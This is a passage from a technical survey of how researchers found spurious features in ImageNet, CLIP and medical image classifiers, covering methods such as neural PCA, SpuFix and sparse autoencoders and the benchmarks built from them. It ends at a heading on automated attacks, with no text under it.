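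The clearest case is "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over parts of the duck, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The "wok" class also has a spurious unit, and noise over that unit's region lowered accuracy by 46 points. The same unit is spurious for "soup bowl", so it probably responds to food, a cue similar to the noodles in the activation atlas.

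Not every unit labelled spurious has an effect this large. The workers judged the most important unit for "bullet train" to be spurious, yet adding noise to its region lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Averaged over all the classes, four standard classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects. Singla and Feizi take this as a sign that classifiers don't distinguish between the two.

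Because the duck stays in the picture throughout this test, the results show only that the network has trouble recognising a drake without clear water around it. They don't show that it would mistake empty water for a drake, which is the kind of mistake someone would need to exploit to cause a particular wrong label.

### Splitting a class score into components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as features that trigger a class by themselves, with no object of that class in the picture. A classifier may reasonably treat a bird feeder as a hint that the blur beside it is a hummingbird, as a person would. The feeder is a harmful feature if the classifier also labels a feeder with no bird at it "hummingbird".

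Their method, neural PCA, applies principal component analysis to the evidence for one class at a time. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the last layer before the class scores, and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

Each entry is the amount that one unit adds to the class score $f_k(x)$, so the score is the sum of the entries plus a constant $b_k$. The researchers average these lists over the training images of the class to get $\bar{\psi}_k$, and then record how each image differs from the average. Principal component analysis finds directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, along which the images differ most. Let $p_l(x)$ be the dot product of an image's difference from the average with direction $v_l$. The difference is then the sum of its parts along the directions:

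$$\psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k = \sum_l p_l(x)\, v_l$$

Adding up the entries on both sides, and then adding back the average and the constant, gives the class score:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + a_k + b_k, \qquad \alpha_l(x) = s_l\, p_l(x)$$

where $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, and $a_k$ is the sum of the entries of the average list. Only the $\alpha_l$ terms vary from picture to picture. Each one is the exact contribution of component $l$ to the score.

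Suppose a network has two units. For "hummingbird", the average list is (3, 1), the constant is 0, and the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A new picture gives the list (7, 3), so its score is 7 + 3 = 10. The list differs from the average by (4, 2). The dot product of this difference with the first direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, and the entries of that direction add up to 1.4, so the first component contributes 4 × 1.4 = 5.6. The second contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding both to the average score of 4 gives 10.

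Looking at differences from the class average is meant to pick out groups of similar pictures within a class. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. A feature like this may add little to a class's average score but account for much of the variation between its pictures.

### Thirteen hours of labelling

Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they took the 128 components along which the images varied most. They visualized each component by changing a plain grey picture, within a fixed limit, to increase the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose visualizations the network most confidently assigned to the class. If one of these visualizations for a bird class shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder may be enough to trigger the label.

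For each of these ten components, a machine-learning researcher looked at a visualization, five top-activating training images and heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the visualization mainly showed something other than the class object, the five images consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed any they disagreed about, leaving 322 components in 233 classes.

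### Photographs with no hummingbird, freight car or koala

The most convincing part of the project is its search for real photographs that show each cue without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by how much the component contributed to the class score. They examined the top 625 that the robust network had assigned to the class, and kept those that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class even though the object was absent.

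All four classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present. They gave the same label to feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, and many of the pictures found there instead showed red flowers, which also appeared in the component's visualization. The researchers therefore searched Flickr for more feeders.

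They also found that the classifiers labelled some pictures of graffiti "freight car" and some pictures of eucalyptus and other plants "koala". One of the plant pictures had a grasshopper in the leaves. Testing on ImageNet would probably not have exposed these mistakes, because an accuracy score doesn't measure how a classifier handles pictures of things that have no class of their own.

The "fireboat" case is different because someone could have found the cause by studying the classifiers' errors, without looking inside the network. Fireboats spray jets of water, and so do many fountains. ImageNet has classes for both, but more of the training images with jets are of fireboats, so the classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat", which lowered the accuracy for "fountain".

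The search left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", the lowest and highest totals among the cases the researchers illustrate. The mistake therefore happens on many ordinary photographs and is not limited to the robust network. These totals are not success rates, however, because some of the other photographs did show the object.

Internal evidence came first in this procedure, and anyone could exploit the cues it found by hanging up a feeder or spraying graffiti on a wall. Graffiti is the least original cue, because Singla and Feizi had already used it in their instructions to the Mechanical Turk workers as an example of something that "is not a part of freight car". They evidently knew that graffiti often appears in freight-car pictures, although they didn't report testing whether graffiti alone produces the label. The feeder and the koala's plants are more plausibly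 new, though only as examples of classifiers' familiar tendency to rely on context.

### A benchmark made of mistakes

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet to compare classifiers. It contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features, one per class, and does not test the other 222 of the 322 features. For a photograph to be included, two people had to agree that it contained the cue but not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to misclassify it.

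The benchmark's score is an AUC (area under the curve), averaged over the 100 classes. For hummingbirds, the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a randomly chosen test photograph of a real hummingbird than to a randomly chosen photograph of the cue. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't tell the two groups apart scores 0.5. In the table below, ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with thousands more classes, and the last column gives the score after a repair called SpuFix.

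| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (Tübingen) | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Maryland) | ImageNet | 57.9% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
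| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G/14 | Larger collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Classifiers that are more accurate or were first trained on a larger dataset generally do better. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is trained to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. The two ConvNeXt-L rows, which compare the same design with and without this extra training, support this explanation.

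These scores don't measure how often a classifier would mislabel feeders in general, because a photograph entered the benchmark only if some classifiers had already failed on it. The selection also puts the four classifiers used in choosing the photographs at a disadvantage. But it doesn't fully explain the robust networks' poor results, because the Maryland network wasn't used in the selection and did almost as badly as the Tübingen one.

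A classifier can also have a high AUC and still give many wrong answers, because the AUC compares probabilities and ignores which class ranks first. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both datasets scores 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, but it labels more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill", only slightly less confidently than it labels real quills. All 75 photographs for the class "puck" are wrongly given that label, which the researchers attribute to the tiny size of the puck in the training images. The classifier appears to have learned to recognise ice hockey instead.

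### Subtracting the feeder

SpuFix uses the same split of the class score to repair a classifier without retraining it. If $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of components that the labellers marked as spurious for class $k$, the new score is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

In the two-unit example, suppose the first component represents the feeder and the picture shows a bee on a feeder. The picture scores 10 for "hummingbird" and 8 for "bee", so the classifier initially chooses "hummingbird". SpuFix removes the feeder's 5.6 points, which lowers the "hummingbird" score to 4.4, and the classifier chooses "bee". If the feeder component had contributed −1, SpuFix would have left the score unchanged, since it removes only positive contributions. A picture of a real hummingbird at a feeder also loses the 5.6 points, so the classifier has to identify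 the hummingbird from the bird itself.

For another classifier, the researchers choose the direction in its last layer whose value rises and falls most closely with the original component over the training images of the class, so nobody has to label anything again.

SpuFix raised the robust network's average score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The score for "flagpole", where the cue is the US flag, rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Before the repair, the network was usually more confident in the label "flagpole" for a flag without a pole than for a real flagpole. The Maryland network improved by almost as much, so the matching works well between similar networks. For the strongest classifiers, the gain was less than 0.01, too small to make much practical difference, although their accuracy barely fell.

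These results are somewhat circular, because the researchers used the same components to select the photographs and to repair the network. They therefore collected 30 more photographs without consulting any network: ten each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings (the cue for "gondola") and US flags. The robust network gave the misleading label to 21 of them before the repair and 7 after it. This small test is also the best evidence of how often the cues mislead a network on photographs that nobody had selected for failure, but it covers only three well-chosen cues and the network most prone to these mistakes.

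### Single units or combinations?

Neuhaus and colleagues argue that the Maryland method misses spurious features because it examines units one at a time. Several of the most important units for a class can respond to the same pictures, so the short list of top units covers fewer distinct features. For "badger", three of the top five units had the same five top-activating images. Principal components are less likely to overlap this way because their directions are at right angles.

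To make the comparison fair, they computed their own components on the Maryland network. The top five units for "hummingbird" all showed similar pictures, and none revealed the feeder, but the components did. The components for "groom" included the bride, ceiling lights and trees. Across all classes, duplicate images were much less common among the components, although two pairs of components for "lumbermill" largely duplicated each other.

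The Tübingen group also objects to using a majority vote to decide whether a unit is spurious. Four of the top five units for "groom" responded to nearly the same thing, but the Mechanical Turk workers judged three of them to be spurious and the fourth to be part of the groom. Three of those four decisions were by three votes to two. The Tübingen group kept a component only if both of its labellers agreed.

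The Maryland approach found 630 spurious features and the Tübingen approach found 322, but these totals are little help in judging which method is better because the groups counted different things. The Maryland workers only had to decide whether a unit responded to something outside the object, while the Tübingen labellers also required a visualization that showed the cue without the object. Despite their higher total, Singla and Feizi reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". This is good evidence that ranking single units by their average contribution misses important cues, although Neuhaus and colleagues built the benchmark from features that their own method had found.

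The stricter definition also excludes some real faults. For example, a classifier might fail to recognise ducks on dry land even if it never mistakes a pond for a duck. A search for harmful features alone would miss this fault.

### Other checks on the labels

The Maryland group replaced its noise test with one that uses unaltered photographs. Wang and colleagues put each class's spurious units on a common scale, then ranked the images in the class by how strongly they activated those units. For "otter", images full of water come first and otters on land come last. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the images without the usual cues. Part of this gap may have other causes, since an otter in an unusual place may also be smaller or harder to see.

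The models also tended to have trouble with the same classes. The correlation between any two models' gaps across classes averaged 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data matter more than model design or training method. This fits the Tübingen finding that cues found in a robust network also fool ordinary ones, and it justifies labelling the units of a single network that nobody would deploy.

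In 15.7% of the classes, models were instead less accurate when the misleading cue was prominent. Their accuracy on "car wheel" images was 54.2 percentage points lower when the picture prominently showed the body of a car, presumably because they named the car rather than the wheel. Many such pictures contain objects from several classes, so part of the problem is that ImageNet gives each picture only one label.

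Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, tested both groups' labels by editing photographs with a diffusion image generator. They adjusted the generator's inputs to raise or lower one unit's activation while keeping the main object nearly unchanged. Raising a unit that the Maryland workers had marked as spurious for "fiddler crab" added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. These edits greatly changed the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab". Changing a unit for "prairie chicken" had the same effects with dry grass.

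They also raised a Tübingen component for "great white shark" in pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, and the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark" for both. The new label alone proves little, because raising a component that contributes to the shark score is bound to push the answer in that direction. The changes in the pictures matter more. The surface of the water looked different, but the boat and the alligator were still there and no part of a shark had appeared.

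### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for similar mistakes in vision-language models without labelling any units. They searched a huge collection of web images for pictures in which a model reports an absent object. The search covered 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, and found more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures that led at least one of three models to make this mistake. PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of natural waterfalls and cartoon frogs.

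They used these pictures to make a benchmark of 1,341 photographs that had fooled two more models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, correctly answered that the object was absent for 76.7% of them, and PaliGemma 2 3B for only 40.9%. As with Spurious ImageNet, selecting pictures this way makes the test much harder than ordinary use.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to suggest cues for the same 100 classes, used an object detector to find pictures with and without each cue, and reported the most misleading cue for each class. The newest model they tested, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model released in February 2026, reported an absent object in 18.8% of pictures with the cue and 1.9% of those without it. The older Qwen2-VL 7B did somewhat better, at 12.1% and 0.5%, and GPT-4o-mini did best, at 5.2% and 0.2%. Picking the worst cue for each class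 exaggerates the differences, but a comparison with a random baseline showed that chance did not explain them. For LLaVA 1.6, the most misleading cue for "bird" was still a feeder, which raised the rate of false reports by 18.3 points.

Better instructions helped only a little. On Spurious ImageNet, Llama 3.2 reported the absent object in 11.0% of pictures with the cue, and in 10.3% when the question named the strongest cue for the class. Asking for a description first lowered the rate to 7.6% for Llama 3.2, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 5.6% for LLaVA. But Qwen2-VL and LLaVA then missed more of the objects that were present without their usual cues, by about 10 to 13 percentage points.

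## What have newer ways of decomposing models found in CLIP and in medical classifiers?

The two surveys of ImageNet classifiers worked because people could recognise what the units, or simple combinations of them, responded to. Units are much harder to interpret in vision transformers, the design behind most current CLIP models. Researchers have therefore turned to methods that break a model's activations into other parts, and several groups have used them on classifiers that read medical images. In the best-tested finding, a skin-cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP treated redness as evidence against melanoma, and it missed many more melanomas when the researchers tinted the photographs red. But researchers already knew that redness could mislead such classifiers. Most of the other audits found either familiar flaws or odd components with no proven effect on a diagnosis.

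### Why single units of a vision transformer are hard to read

InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 replace negative totals with zero, so a high activation usually means that a particular pattern is present. Vision transformers often omit this step. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, argue that omitting it lets one unit carry several signals at once. For each unit, they measured how similar the images that most activate it are to each other, using a measure much like the Clarity Score used to find the heads in CLIP that respond to text. Vision transformers generally scored lower than ResNets. The scores seem meaningful, since they agreed well with the judgements of more than 200 people (correlations above 0.74).

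In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues also warn against relying on single units in medical models, partly because, as Neuhaus and colleagues noted, several units can respond to the same thing.

### A few components instead of many units

A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns across many units. It rewrites a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i} a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

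The directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ and the constant $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every picture, and $a_i$ is how active component $i$ is in a given picture. The error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the part of the activations that the sum doesn't reproduce. Training keeps $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ small while allowing only a few components to be active at a time. To calculate $a_i$, the autoencoder subtracts $\mathbf{b}$ from the activations, multiplies the result by a learned table of weights, adds another constant and sets all but the largest results to zero. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), which does this for models of tissue images, keeps an average of 64 components per image patch.

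Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If a picture produces the activations (3, 4), they could be written as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second. The autoencoder instead uses 5 times (0.6, 0.8), because that needs only one component. Two units can therefore represent three features, and someone who looked at either unit alone would not see the third.

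*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) measured how well the units of DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and the components of a sparse autoencoder match broad categories. None of the model's 61,440 units met the looser of two thresholds. Of the 491,520 autoencoder components, 479 (about one in a thousand) met the stricter threshold, compared with six of the same number of random directions. So the autoencoder found some categories that no single unit represented.

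### What CLIP's components represent

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several CLIP models. Each autoencoder had 30,000 components, with at most 64 active per picture, and worked on the class token after the last transformer block, just before CLIP produces its final encoding.

In one of the larger models, 17,455 components were active often enough to study. Most were hard to interpret because their top-activating images had little in common. Components that activated more strongly tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.75). The researchers labelled each component automatically by comparing its top-activating images with the class names in ImageNet-21k. This produced 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for components from principal component analysis.

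Some strongly active components matched none of the names well. They responded to clip art, scenes from video games, image captions, watermarks or car logos. Like the mixed units in InceptionV1, these components are odd but not necessarily flaws. To find flaws, the researchers had to work out when a component pushes CLIP towards a wrong answer.

### Flagging components that matter more than they should

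CLIP's score for a picture and a caption is the cosine similarity $y$ of their encodings. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues define a component's attribution as the amount by which $y$ would fall if the component's activation were zero. Recalculating $y$ for every component would be slow, so they estimate the amount from the gradient:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

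This is the activation atlas's calculation, applied to the autoencoder's components.

To check the estimates, the researchers removed the ten highest-ranked components from each picture one at a time. Similarity generally fell fastest when they ranked components by attribution, and much more slowly when they ranked them by activation alone. In two models, the first component chosen by activation gave an unusual result, which suggests that a highly active component can contribute nothing to the answer or even count against it.

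They then looked for components that contributed unusually much to wrong matches. For each ImageNet class, they calculated the attribution of every component on about 200 pictures of the class, and recorded its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Next they collected pictures from other classes that CLIP nevertheless matched well with the class name. On each of these they calculated

$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

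and flagged components with $z$ above 3 that were active on at least ten pictures. Take "crane", the bird. A component for construction machinery might have a mean attribution of 0.002 on pictures of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If its attribution is 0.03 on a photograph of a building site, $z$ is 7, and the rule flags it.

The rule flags only possible failures, so the researchers inspected the flagged components by hand and sorted the 232 failures into four groups. They then tested whether better wording would help. One change put the class name into templates such as "an image of a…", and the other used ImageNet's full class description instead of its short name. They again scored the results with an AUC, which compares real pictures of the class with the misleading ones.

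| Kind of failure | Cases | Change with templates | Change with full description | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words ("crane") | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Written text in the picture | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious cues | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Full descriptions helped with ambiguous words because the extra words show which meaning is intended, but no wording helped with spurious cues. Larger CLIP models did better but made the same kinds of mistakes. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image encodings did better with ambiguity and written text, but worse with spurious cues. This makes sense, because such a classifier doesn't use the class name but can learn to use anything in the training pictures that predicts the label.

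The total overstates how much was new. Two thirds of the cases come from class names that fit more than one thing, which is as much a fault of the name as of the model. Radford and colleagues had already used the two kinds of crane as an example in 2021. Typographic attacks were also well known. For spurious cues, the test pictures included 50 features taken from Spurious ImageNet, and it is unclear whether the 57 cases include them. If they do, the audit added only seven. The test pictures had also already fooled one CLIP model, so the scores don't measure how often CLIP makes such mistakes in ordinary use.

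### Redness and missed melanomas

The same researchers then trained a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other skin lesions, using image encodings from WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-lesion model also used to test defences against written words. The training set had 3,629 photographs of melanomas and 4,000 of other lesions from ISIC 2019, a public collection. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on such photographs, they found that two of the most influential components for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink colouring. These components accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output on average.

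If the classifier uses redness as evidence against melanoma, adding red should make it miss melanomas and recognise more of the harmless lesions. To test this, the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum, and measured the accuracy again.

| Photographs | Original | With red added |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Not melanoma | 68.1% | 82.8% |

As predicted, accuracy fell for melanomas and rose for harmless lesions, which shows that the classifier shifted towards "not melanoma". If the tint had only made the photographs harder to read, accuracy would probably have fallen for both groups. Among 100 melanomas, the classifier would miss about 20 more with the tint than without it.

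Doubling the red values also makes a photograph brighter, and a matching test with green or blue would have shown whether the colour itself was responsible. The repair provides some of this missing evidence. The researchers took the average encoding of photographs that strongly activated one of the red components, and subtracted the average for photographs that activated it weakly. The difference, $\mathbf{u}$, is a direction that stands for redness. They then retrained the linear classifier on altered encodings

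$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.5. Each encoding therefore moved by up to a quarter of $\mathbf{u}$ in either direction, which made redness a less reliable clue. After retraining, the tint lowered melanoma accuracy by only 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

The repair changed encodings, but the test changed pixels, so the result is less circular than SpuFix's score, which was measured on photographs chosen with the same components. Training the classifier to ignore the component's direction removed about three quarters of the harm, which links the component to the mistake. In the retrained classifier, the component became evidence for melanoma. The researchers note that this could be correct if the lesion itself is red, since some melanomas are.

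The finding about the red component is much closer to a verified discovery than the list with clip art and car logos, because it led to a specific prediction about diagnoses that the test could have refuted. A component for clip art shows that CLIP represents clip art, but not what mistakes CLIP makes. Someone could exploit the classifier's response to red by tinting a photograph, although an accidental tint from lighting or a camera seems a more realistic danger.

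The case fails the second criterion, that nobody already knew of the flaw. SemanticLens, by an overlapping team, had listed red-hued skin among the misleading cues reported in earlier work on skin lesions. The likely source is also visible in the ISIC 2019 data, where *ICON decomposition* (2026) found a correlation of 0.22 between red colouring and ordinary moles. The researchers had trained the affected classifier for the study, and it was not used in a clinic.

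### Searching a model's units by description

SemanticLens tries to make single units easier to search. For each unit, it collects the images that activate the unit most, crops them to the relevant part, encodes them with a CLIP-type model and averages the encodings to represent the unit. A user can type "watermark" and find the units whose averages are closest to that word, or list the units that match none of the expected words. SemanticLens uses the method of Achtibat and colleagues to estimate how much each unit contributed to an answer.

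Dreyer, Berend and colleagues listed the features they expected a ResNet-50 to use for ImageNet's "ox" class, such as horns and fur. Some important units matched nothing on the list. The images associated with these units showed palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. Many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen, which explains the palm trees and the people. Carts were also important.

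They tested these cues on ox-free pictures generated with Stable Diffusion. When the pictures contained only one cue, the network almost always gave a real ox a higher "ox" score than these pictures (an AUC above 0.98). When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers for more than half of them. This confirms that the cues matter when they occur together. However, a top-five answer is a weaker result than a final answer, and generated pictures are weaker evidence than the photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected.

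The researchers examined 26 more classes, and the network used some background or spurious feature for every one. Snow contributed to "shovel", children to "screwdriver" and dark-skinned people to "steel drum". The "steel drum" result may point to unfair treatment, but a unit's contribution doesn't show that the network would classify a portrait of a Black person as a steel drum.

They also audited a VGG-16 melanoma classifier. They started with cues from earlier research, including hairs, plasters, rulers and red skin, and searched for units that matched. They found units for red skin and blue plasters that counted towards "not melanoma", and one for rulers that counted slightly more towards melanoma. To test the cues, they pasted plasters and rulers into photographs that had none, or added a red tint.

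The red-skin unit correctly suggested that colour mattered, but adding a red tint apparently had the opposite effect to the one expected. The unit supported "not melanoma", so more red should have made harmless lesions easier to recognise. Instead, accuracy on harmless lesions fell by more than 20%, even after the researchers had removed 40 of the layer's 512 units, including those for the known cues. They describe the original network as only slightly more sensitive. A uniform tint may affect the network differently from naturally red skin, or the remaining units may respond to red in the opposite way. Only retraining on photographs with artificial plasters, rulers and tints greatly reduced the problem.

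*Nature Machine Intelligence* published SemanticLens in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute. Both Dreyer teams work there, so the two melanoma studies don't independently confirm each other.

### Logos, people and fine detail

Kauffmann and colleagues, whose work on chest X-rays and garbage trucks illustrated the criteria earlier, studied models that had not yet been trained for a particular task. These models produce encodings instead of class scores, so the researchers explained why two pictures have similar encodings.

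The similarity is the dot product of the two encodings, which is a sum with one term for each entry $k$. If the encodings are (2, 1) and (3, 4), the similarity is 6 + 4 = 10. Layer-wise relevance propagation can divide each entry among the pixels of its own picture. The researchers' method, BiLRP, multiplies these shares for every pair of pixels and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

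Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is entry $k$ of the encoding of picture $x$, and $\otimes$ means multiplying all the pairs. If a logo accounts for 1 of the 2 in the first picture and 2 of the 3 in the second, the pair of logos adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the similarity.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn without captions by matching altered versions of the same picture, recognized garbage trucks by the truck itself, while CLIP used a logo. In photographs of people with fish, all three models gave more weight to the people than to the fish. The researchers then trained classifiers on the encodings and tested them on pictures where these cues no longer helped. They put a logo on every truck picture, and for fish they kept only the pictures with people.

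| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP with text features removed | 85.2% | 85.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo hardly affected the other networks, so it didn't simply hide important parts of the trucks. Removing the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text restored nearly all the lost accuracy, which also supports the explanation.

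Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these behaviors more to the training methods than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by comparing two random crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle often appears in both. If they are right, collecting more pictures would not fix the problem.

Like the horse and the watermark, this study is a borderline case because BiLRP identifies regions of images, not an internal feature. The researchers used internal features only to repair the flaw. However, they made their prediction before the test, and the flaw would affect any classifier built on the same encodings.

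Their third example is a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compared each photograph with pictures of flawless products. The explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail unrelated to the defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out fine detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the photographs beforehand solved the problem.

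### Audits of chest X-rays and other medical images

Many recent studies describe the components of medical and self-supervised models without looking for a flaw. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten components are enough to recover 87.8% of a model's performance. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also switches components off in DINOv2. Without its "bed" component, the system labelled a bedspread as a table. This shows that the component affects the output, but the system made the mistake only because the researchers had switched the component off.

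*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports that one head in a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of a chest X-ray, where a label was printed in the corner. In 123 of 200 X-rays, the head paid more than twice as much attention to that corner as to the centre. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those 123 X-rays and stayed the same in the others.

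They then switched off the head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest conditions. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the X-rays where the head had focused on the corner and for 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more suspicious heads changed the diagnosis for 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many parts of the network carry the same information about the label, and that inspecting a model's internals reveals things that testing its behaviour cannot.

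The results don't support this conclusion, because they would also be expected if the head responded to the label but the diagnosis didn't depend on it. Painting over the label and checking whether the diagnosis changes could help decide between these explanations. The researchers painted over the labels but measured only where the head attended. The head is worth investigating, especially since earlier work found that chest X-ray classifiers can rely on hospital markings, but nobody has shown that it causes a wrong diagnosis.

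Other studies plant a flaw to test whether an audit can find it. In *DDxBasis* (2026), the flaw was a green dot that a skin-lesion classifier had learned to treat as evidence of melanoma. The method splits the melanoma score into parts and uses a medical image-and-text model to name the relevant one. In all three runs, "a green dot" ranked above every clinical term and dots of five other colours. However, the researchers located the relevant part by comparing the same images with and without the dot, and they had included the right answer in the list of candidate names. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have neither advantage. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) notes that such checks had been missing for the clinical signs that dermatologists use.

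Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, avoid the short list by testing about 20,000 common English words along with medical terms. CLIP rates how well each word fits each picture. For every word $k$, they find the direction $\mathbf{v}_k$ in the target model's activations that best predicts these ratings. They then calculate how much the model's score $S$ for "malignant" would rise if the activations moved in that direction, averaged over $N$ pictures:

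$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{a_i} S(a_i)\cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

In a trial with artificial pictures, the researchers trained a model to treat a feature as evidence against a label, then audited it on pictures where the feature and the label went together. Their method identified the feature's true effect in 92% of runs, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between pictures and answers. The new method failed for features defined by their position in the picture, which heatmaps reveal easily.

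Janizek and colleagues applied it to photographs of skin lesions and report that they confirmed its suggestions by editing the pictures by hand. Most of the other audits lack this combination of a broad search and a behavioural check. But ordinary testing had revealed the failure that prompted the study. Earlier researchers had found that giving GPT-4o worked examples improved its diagnoses for people with darker skin and worsened them for people with lighter skin. Janizek and colleagues needed a model whose activations they could inspect, so they looked for the cause in OpenFlamingo, an open model with a similar problem.

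Some recent evidence of medical shortcuts came from editing input images rather than inspecting internal features. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add diseases to chest X-rays and found that leading models often took signs of one disease as evidence of another. Training on the edited X-rays reduced the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removed one patch at a time from a picture and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. If the patches that mattered most lay outside the object, the model was probably relying on a spurious cue. Tests on ImageNet and on images of breast masses showed that models with the same design could differ greatly depending on how they had been trained.

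## Can software turn internal features into attacks without a person browsing them?

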